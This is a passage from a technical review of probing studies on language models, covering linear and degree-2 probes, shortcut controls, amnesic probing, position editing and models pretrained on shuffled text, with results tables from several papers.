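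*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) offers a principled way to go beyond linear probes. Two models can produce identical outputs while their final hidden states differ by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should therefore be able to make the same predictions before and after such a change. Lee and Kondor prove that the only families with finitely many weights that meet this requirement are the polynomials up to a fixed degree, which is 1 for linear probes.

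This is useful for distance. No linear function of two joined hidden states can compute unsigned distance, but (w·h_i − w·h_j)² gives the squared distance if w reads position, and it is a polynomial of degree 2. Structural probes are also of degree 2. A general degree-2 probe on two joined RoBERTa vectors would need about 1.2 million weights, so Lee and Kondor restrict theirs to a few products of linear functions. A single product is enough for squared distance. On a task that depends on agreement between two tokens, their one-product probe beat a linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points across several sizes of the Pythia decoder. (The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

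Many researchers still start with a linear probe. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy in preliminary tests but led to the same conclusions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns against treating a linear probe's failure as proof that the information is absent, since nonlinear probes have recovered syntax more accurately than linear ones in several languages.

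Zhang and McCoy avoided part of the dispute by deriving linear probes from a formula. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, then fitted a formula that combines a vector for each number with a vector for its place. The resulting probes identified the number at each place about as well as probes trained in the usual way. Fitting the formula still used the correct numbers and places, but it did not optimise for probe accuracy.

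### Words and sentence length as shortcuts

Some tokens indicate their position. In English text, a capitalised "The" usually opens a sentence and a full stop almost always closes it. In a 20-token sentence, 37 of the 190 pairs include the first or last token. A probe that recognises only those two tokens can order these pairs correctly and guess half of the others, for an accuracy of about 60 percent without any position information.

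The no-position encoder's score of 50 to 53 percent suggests that the first word and final punctuation didn't help much in the test by Ravishankar and colleagues, perhaps because the two held-out places were rarely at the start or end of a sentence. Other samples of pairs could give a different result, and none of the order studies seems to have measured these two cues separately.

Holding out vocabulary removes only part of the problem, because a probe that has learned that "However" comes early will probably guess the same for "Moreover", which has a similar vector. Shuffling the words within the probe's sentences is a stronger control because it breaks the relation between words and their positions. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany et al., 2016) applied this control to an order probe on averaged word vectors, which contain no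 information about order. Accuracy was above chance on ordinary sentences and fell to chance on shuffled ones, so the probe had relied entirely on the usual order of English words.

In the same test, accuracy fell only slightly for a recurrent encoder trained on ordinary text, so this encoder did represent the order of its input. The small drop may have occurred because the encoder depended somewhat on normal word order or because the probe lost its lexical shortcut.

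Sentence length can also inflate a position probe's score, since length alone could account for an R² of about 0.25. In the worst case, a probe with an R² of 0.60 gets all of that 0.25 from length. Its R² among sentences of the same length would then be (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47, and the earlier formula would predict an order accuracy of 74 percent. The word-shuffled model scored 65 to 72 percent, so length could explain much of the gap between its position and order scores, but probably not all of it.

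Sentence length also helps predict tree distance. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell built a baseline that predicts the same tree for all sentences of equal length, whatever their words, using the most common links between each pair of positions. On ordinary text, BERT's structural probe beat this baseline by only 0.078 in the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances.

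### Nonsense words

Maudslay and Cotterell tested whether syntactic probes depend on word meaning. They took parsed sentences from the English Web Treebank and replaced many nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words that had the same grammatical endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The syntax trees and the number of words between any two words stayed the same. They trained probes for the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on ordinary sentences, then tested them on both the original and the altered sentences.

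One probe learned to predict distances whose minimum spanning tree matches the true tree. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences, though with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe's lead over the length baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 for BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 for RoBERTa. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking neighbouring words in a chain.

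Since linear distance was the same in both versions, the drop must come from the change of words. It doesn't show that the models lack syntax because, as Maudslay and Cotterell point out, a probe trained on ordinary words may fail on nonsense words even if the model represents their syntax. Nonsense words are also likely to split into more subword tokens, which would change token positions even though word positions stay the same.

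Testing probes on nonsense words would be valuable for the models trained on shuffled text. A linear parsing probe recovered about 57 percent of heads from both the word-shuffled and corpus-resampled models of Sinha and colleagues, but it could have relied on word identity, position or both. Nonsense words would remove much of the information about word identity while leaving position largely intact.

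### Random encoders and leftover position signals

Random encoders often do well on probing tasks. Wieting and Kiela (2019) found in *No Training Required* that random sentence encoders were competitive with trained ones on some SentEval tasks. But what a comparison with a random encoder shows depends on the property being probed. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested grammatical features of words, such as tense, in random versions of two multilingual encoders. Perturbing the input changed accuracy by less than 1 percent, because the probes relied almost entirely on word identity. Since these tasks didn't need order information, the result doesn't show that the encoders lacked it.

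The baseline also depends on which parts of the model are randomised. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised the rest. Doing the same to RoBERTa would keep its trained position embeddings, so the baseline would include some of what training added. A study of word order therefore needs both a fully random copy, which shows what the architecture supplies, and a copy with trained embeddings and random layers, which shows what the trained layers add.

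In trained encoders, position embeddings can also leave traces that have little to do with a word's position. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that a few of the 768 numbers in each hidden state are extreme for almost every word. The 557th number is the smallest in 96.6 percent of BERT's hidden states, and the 588th is always the largest in RoBERTa's.

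The same extreme numbers appear in the position embeddings. Luo and colleagues tested the connection by training two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position embeddings and one without. Only the model with position embeddings developed an extreme number, at a different place in the vector. This is good evidence that position embeddings cause the extremes, although the model without them was also far worse at predicting words, with a perplexity of 354 compared with 4.3.

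Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer to classify a token's position. Its accuracy was almost perfect in the lowest three layers and gradually fell above them, more so in BERT than in RoBERTa. The extreme numbers contributed more to the probe's predictions than the average number did, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that the extreme numbers encode position. However, their probe had no constant term. A number that is large for every token can serve as one, so it could contribute a lot without varying by position.

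A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would help here. When Wang and colleagues probed decoders for grammaticality, even probes on small random sets of neurons did fairly well, which suggests that the information was widely spread. Probes on carefully chosen neurons did better, particularly when the sets were very small.

The extreme numbers in hidden states can distort measures of distance by making all the states look alike. In RoBERTa, two random words have an average cosine similarity above 0.5, and setting the extreme numbers to zero removes most of this similarity. A structural probe is less affected because it subtracts one hidden state from another, which cancels any value they share. Ridge regression penalises large weights, so it favours numbers that vary widely because they need only small weights. Rescaling every number to the same average and spread before fitting avoids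 this preference.

### Which studies ran which controls

None of the main studies of order and distance is known to have combined an untrained model, held-out words and a strictly linear probe. The table shows the gaps. "Unknown" means that the published description doesn't mention the control, and "degree 2" means that the probe multiplies or squares linear functions of the hidden states. The decoders without position encodings that Haviv et al., Chi et al. and Zuo et al. studied can't serve as an order-free baseline, because their causal mask gives them order information.

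| Study | Target | Untrained model | No-position model | Held-out words | Control task | Varied training size | Strictly linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravishankar and colleagues | Order and position | No | Yes | Position only | Unknown | Order only | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Position | Unknown | Yes, but probe score unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Adi and colleagues | Order | Unknown | Averaged word vectors | Unknown | Shuffled sentences | Unknown | No |
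| Haviv and colleagues | Position | Unknown | Model studied | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Chi and colleagues (random decoder) | Position | Yes | Model studied | Random vectors, no words | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Zuo and colleagues | Position | Yes | Model studied | Held-out digits | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Enouen and Galhotra | List order | Unknown | Hybrid only | Unknown | Object in the box | Unknown | Yes |
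| Hewitt and Manning | Tree distance | Recurrent network | Word vectors without context | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Degree 2 |
| Limisiewicz and Mareček | Linear and tree distance | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Random trees | Unknown | Degree 2 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Syntactic links | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Degree 2 and nonlinear |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | Tree distance | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Degree 2 |
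| Maudslay and Cotterell | Tree distance | Unknown | Unknown | Nonsense words | Unknown | Unknown | Degree 2 |

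## Tests of whether models use the order that probes find

A linear probe can predict a word's position fairly well from the word-shuffled model's hidden states, but this doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on position. To test this dependence, researchers have to change the training task, the hidden states or the input, and see whether the model behaves differently.

### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

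In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A comparison version had the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained a nonlinear probe to tell past from present tense, for which chance accuracy is 50 percent.

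| Encoder | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| Recurrent network, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Recurrent network, maximum of states | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 |

The probe did almost as well when tense was useless for the task. The test verbs didn't appear in its training data, so it wasn't memorising verbs. The automatic tense labels agreed with SentEval's labels only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense verbs probably remained in the control data, but they are unlikely to explain such similar scores.

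Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell from 75–84 percent to 60–63 percent. Position embeddings could similarly let probes find word order in RoBERTa, since residual connections carry them to later layers whether or not those layers use them.

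### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Amnesic probing tests for use by deleting a property from the hidden states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the method and applied it to BERT in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property. If it does no better than chance, there is nothing to remove.
2. Take the direction w that the probe relies on and subtract each hidden state's component along it, which gives h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w. For example, if w is (1, 1) and h is (5, 1), then w·h is 6 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the result is (5, 1) − 3·(1, 1) = (2, −2). The probe's weighted sum is now 0 for every word.
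3. Train a new probe on the altered states, because other directions may contain the same information. Repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered states to the model's output layer and measure how much its word predictions change.

Removing any directions could reduce accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the drop.

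Phrase boundaries were the clearest case of unused information. A linear probe detected the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common answer. Removing this information changed BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.0 to 94.2 percent, figures that are high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, so BERT may use them a little in the setting it was trained for. Across the six properties tested with visible words, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the effect of removal (a rank correlation of 0.085).

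However, their removal method is crude. To delete information about the types of syntactic links, they removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7 percent, but it also fell to 12 percent when they removed 738 random directions instead.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, from the average hidden state of all other words to the average for words with that label. LEACE also removes few directions and provably leaves no linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.1 percent before any removal.

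| Method | Directions removed | Link types removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

With repeated probes, removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones the probes found, so the 85-point drop is not evidence that BERT uses link types. The precise methods do provide evidence that it does, but with them the drop is 7 to 15 points.

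### Removing or editing position

Mean projection would suit position well. For sentences of up to 30 words, it would treat each position as a label and remove at most 29 of RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, or under 4 percent. Every position would then have the same average hidden state, so a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the average position. If the model still predicted masked words as well as before, it would not be relying on the position information that linear probes find.

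No one seems to have run this test on the word-shuffled model or on a decoder without position encodings. It would need some care:

- **Related properties.** As Elazar and colleagues point out, a word's position is correlated with its syntactic function. English subjects tend to come early, so removing position also removes some syntax.
- **Nonlinear information.** A linear method can't remove the variance signal that Chi and colleagues found in untrained decoders, so a model could keep using position after the removal.
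- **Choice of layer.** Lequeu and colleagues found that their encoder used position in its middle layers and discarded it in the last. Removing it only from the last layer could suggest that a model never used it.
- **Collateral damage.** *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a useful check. After using LEACE to remove syntax from a translation model, the researchers confirmed that the hidden states still supported word-for-word translation, which needs no syntax.

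The closest published experiment is by Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*. They trained six-layer decoders to classify how far apart two marked words were in a random sequence. They then removed either the position embeddings or random vectors of the same length, one layer at a time. In the decoder with only position embeddings, removing them at any layer hurt performance more than removing random vectors there. In a decoder that also had rotary encoding, the difference vanished after the second layer.

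Gu and colleagues conclude that rotary encoding suppresses position in the hidden states. But removing a vector has no special effect whether the vector is already gone or is still there but unused. A position probe on the same layers could distinguish these cases. Later layers might also represent position in new directions, which subtracting the original embeddings would not remove.

The decoder without position encodings scored 3.5 percent on the distance task, while the one with rotary encoding scored 92.6 percent. The causal mask gave the decoder without encodings some position information, but it didn't learn to turn this into distances between particular words.

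Researchers can also test whether a model uses order by editing that information instead of deleting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that removing information tests whether a behaviour depends on it, while replacing activations tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited order this way in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. Their prompts listed seven statements such as "the coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ended with "Box Z contains the". In the middle layers of Llama 2, they found a direction along which the hidden state of the final "Z" increased the later the statement about Box Z came in the list.

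Moving this hidden state one step along the direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee". After three steps, the model most often answered with the object in the fourth statement. The method also worked on other models, including Llama 3 and Pythia. To check that the direction didn't just encode token position, Dai and colleagues put filler words before the list, which moves every statement to a later position without changing their order. The filler's length barely correlated with the hidden state's place along the direction.

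This is good evidence that language models use a linear representation of order, but the models were trained on ordinary text and the evidence concerns the order of statements in short, artificial lists. Later studies describe the representation in more detail. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds that order of mention takes up only two or three dimensions in the space where queries and keys interact. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) finds that models count the stated facts, not the things mentioned in them, and that places in the middle of a list lie closer together in the representation.

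### Shuffling the text before a prediction

To test whether their no-position decoder needed token order, Haviv and colleagues picked a random token in a text, shuffled all the tokens before it and measured how well the decoder predicted the chosen token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. The unit is probably bits, since the decoder's perplexity of 13.1 corresponds to 3.7 bits. If so, the rise is equivalent to going from a choice among 16 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 2,000.

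They infer that the decoder uses the position information that their probe found. The test shows that the decoder's predictions depend strongly on order, but they could do so without using that information. A decoder predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last token in its input. A model that uses only that token, and has learned that "Francisco" often follows "San", would have no information about position. Shuffling would still harm its predictions badly, because a different token would usually come last.

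A similar experiment suggests that misplaced recent words account for much of the damage. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 Small 50 tokens of context and averaged its predictions over every possible order of the last few tokens. Its perplexity was 30 with the true order, 49 when the order of the last two tokens was unknown, and 177 when the order of the last seven was unknown. They explain that the most recent words predict the next one best, and shuffling often moves them further back. They also cite Khandelwal and colleagues (2018), who found that the order of distant words has little effect on next-word prediction.

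Keeping the last ten tokens in place and shuffling only the earlier ones would remove this problem. But even a large loss in that test wouldn't show that the decoder uses the position signal. Under a causal mask, each token's hidden state depends on which tokens came before it, so shuffling changes the content of the hidden states as well as their positions. Showing that the decoder uses the signal would require an intervention on the signal itself, such as mean projection.

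### What the shuffled models can do after fine-tuning

The word-shuffled model never trained on ordinary sentences, so its performance on language tasks gives a rough idea of how much those tasks need natural word order. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned their models on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and on PAWS. Ravishankar and colleagues later tested the same models on SuperGLUE, a harder set, and on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references. These are some of the results, with F1 scores for ReCoRD and accuracy for the other tasks.

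| Task | What the model judges | Natural-order | Word-shuffled | No-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 91.3 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| PAWS | Whether sentences with similar words are paraphrases | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
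| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WSC | Who or what a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a gap | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a statement about a news story | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

On the accuracy-based GLUE tasks and PAWS, the word-shuffled model averaged 3.3 points below the natural-order model, while the no-position encoder and the corpus-resampled model were both about 18 points below it. The average leaves out CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability whose results varied widely between runs. Learning which words occur together in a sentence is therefore enough for most of the natural-order model's performance on these tasks, provided the model also has position embeddings.

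PAWS gives the best evidence that the word-shuffled model can use order. Many of its sentence pairs differ mainly in word order, like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The no-position encoder can't tell such sentences apart. The word-shuffled model scored 32 points higher, so it must have been using order by the end of fine-tuning.

The word-shuffled model could have learned to use word order during fine-tuning, which used ordinary sentences. To test this, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in the fine-tuning data and kept the test sentences in normal order. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI, so order matters little for those tasks. It fell noticeably on several others, especially PAWS, CoLA and RTE (another test of whether one sentence follows from another). The word-shuffled model's scores also dropped, so it had been learning to use word order from the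 fine-tuning sentences.

Pretraining on shuffled text may have made this easier by training the network to use its position embeddings. Ravishankar and colleagues added new, random position embeddings to the no-position encoder just before fine-tuning it on five GLUE tasks. Its scores didn't improve, except on MNLI, where adding random noise also helped a little. When they replaced the natural-order model's position embeddings with sinusoidal ones, its scores fell considerably. A network evidently needs a lot of training to use a particular set of position embeddings. But several of these tasks hardly depend on order, so PAWS would have been a better test of whether a network can learn to use new ones during fine-tuning.

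### Grammar tests without a trained probe

A model's word probabilities can show whether it uses order, without a probe or fine-tuning. The tester hides the verb in a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and compares the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is". To favor "are", the model has to connect the verb to "keys" rather than "cabinet", and the main clue to that connection in English is word order.

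Sinha and colleagues ran three sets of such tests. On all three, the natural-order model favored the correct word most strongly, and every shuffled model did much worse. The shuffled models improved slightly as their training text kept longer runs of words together. Trained probes had made some of these models look equal. For example, the natural-order model and the model trained on runs of four words looked equal under the linear parsing probe.

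But their measure exaggerates the difference. They subtracted the wrong word's probability from the right word's, instead of counting how often the right word was more probable. Suppose one model gives "are" a probability of 60 percent and "is" 2 percent, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.02 percent. Both models rate "are" 30 times as probable as "is", but the difference is 58 percentage points for the first and only 0.58 for the second. The word-shuffled model predicts ordinary text very badly, so it would score low on this measure even if it usually gave the right word the higher probability. They chose differences because a correct ranking means little when both probabilities are tiny. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities would have separated grammatical preference from general confidence.

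### Co-occurrence or undemanding benchmarks?

Sinha and colleagues argue that models like RoBERTa succeed on language tasks almost entirely because they learn which words occur together. They also acknowledge that the tasks might be too easy to reveal the importance of word order. Both can be true, because knowing which words occur together is usually enough for tasks that rarely require word order.

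Results on the harder tasks support the second explanation. Ravishankar and colleagues found that the gap between the natural-order and word-shuffled models averaged 8.1 points on the SuperGLUE tasks and WinoGrande. This average excludes COPA and MultiRC; the gap on MultiRC was only 1.75 points. They illustrate WSC with "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit the other words equally well, so the model has to work out from the order who explained the theory to whom. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were also filtered to remove examples that a model could solve through superficial cues.

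The word-shuffled model can be fewer points behind the natural-order model on one task than on another, yet keep less of that model's advantage over the no-position encoder. On ReCoRD it is 12.4 points behind the natural-order model but 37 points ahead of the encoder, so it keeps 75 percent of the advantage. On WinoGrande it is only 7.2 points behind but keeps 29 percent, and on WSC it keeps none. The two pronoun tasks are therefore better evidence than ReCoRD that some tasks need natural word order in pretraining. Preserving short runs of words helps only partly. The model trained on runs of four words nearly matches the natural-order model on PAWS, with 94.3 percent, but reaches only 59.5 percent on WinoGrande.

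The shuffled models' scores also can't show how an ordinary model solves these tasks, because two models can get the same answers in different ways. Whitammer and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning BERT on ordinary text and then changing the word order of the test sentences, either at random or to an order GPT-2 had inferred from the unordered words.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Inferred order |
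|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

BERT clearly depends on word order, because putting the words in random order lowers its accuracy by 11 to 18 points on the first three tasks. An order guessed from the words alone restores just under half of that loss on SST-2 and about three-quarters of it on MNLI and QNLI, so MNLI and QNLI require fairly little information from the original word order. A model that learned from natural text may therefore use word order extensively even when the benchmark doesn't require it. The word-shuffled model's small deficit is a much better measure of how much the benchmark requires word order than of how much an ordinary model uses it.

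### Restoring scrambled sentences

A probe can recover word order from an unshuffled sentence even if the model has learned nothing about English, because the model receives the correct order as input. In a reconstruction test, the model receives the words out of order. To turn "cat the chased dog the" into "the dog chased the cat", it must have learned something about English word order.

Whitammer and colleagues tested GPT-2 this way without any further training. Their procedure starts from a random order, cuts the sentence into pieces and rearranges them. If GPT-2 gives the new sentence a higher probability, the procedure keeps it and tries again. On *Wall Street Journal* sentences, which averaged 23 words, the results with GPT-2 Small had a BLEU score of 50. (BLEU measures the overlap in short runs of words, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100.)

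GPT-2 did much better with short stretches of text in context. Among the 5,040 possible orders of seven tokens, it gave the true order the highest probability in 83 percent of cases. Longer sentences often have several plausible orders, and GPT-2 on average gave the reconstructed *Journal* sentences slightly higher probability than the originals. In one Wikipedia sentence, an essay by Mao Zedong developed a thesis of Marx and Lenin. In the reconstruction, the essay was by Marx and Lenin and the thesis was Mao's. A model can learn which orders are likely, but the words alone don't always determine which order the writer used.

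The same procedure would probably fail with the word-shuffled model. That model predicts shuffled text better than ordinary text, so a search for the order it predicts best would tend to move away from English word order.

Models trained on scrambled text can learn to restore some sentences if they get examples. Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, started from GPT-2 models that Kallini and colleagues had trained on "impossible languages". They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original sentences, using the same kind of scrambling as in its earlier training:

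- **Partial reversal** reverses everything after a random point, which a special token marks.
- **Local shuffling** rearranges tokens within windows of three.
- **Full shuffling** rearranges the whole sentence.

The short sentences came from transcribed speech and averaged 12 words in the test set, while the long sentences came from books and averaged 47. The table shows the share of test sentences that the models restored exactly and an F1 score for recovering the original syntactic links, including their type and direction.

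| Scrambling | Exact, short | Exact, long | Link F1, short | Link F1, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | 29% | 52% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Local shuffling | 17% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Full shuffling | 23% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |

With full shuffling, the model restored almost a quarter of the short sentences but almost none of the long ones. Very short sentences probably raise the first figure, since three words have only six possible orders. With the other two kinds of scrambling, long sentences were easier, perhaps because they gave the model more context and more text to learn from. Exact matches also understate what the models recovered, since reconstruction raised the link score of the fully shuffled short sentences from 0.18 to 0.51.

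Mohammadi and colleagues also measured the average linear distance between syntactically linked words. For locally shuffled short sentences, it was 2.28 in the model's output and 2.49 in the originals, which they interpret as a bias towards short links. The average can be close to natural even when the reconstructions are wrong. For fully shuffled long sentences, it was 3.20 in the output and 3.16 in the originals, though almost none of the sentences were right. The researchers describe this output as fluent, which seems generous, since in their separate perplexity test ordinary GPT-2 gave the reconstructions of fully shuffled text a perplexity of 1,398, compared with 129 for the original text.

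The models could have learned normal English order during fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning pairs contained over a million words of correctly ordered English for the short sentences and about four million for the long ones. These results therefore don't show that the models had learned it from scrambled text. Fine-tuning an untrained GPT-2 on the same pairs would show how much the earlier training on scrambled text contributed. Mohammadi and colleagues are now studying whether fine-tuning changes the models' internal representations, and whether the models use the syntax that these representations encode.
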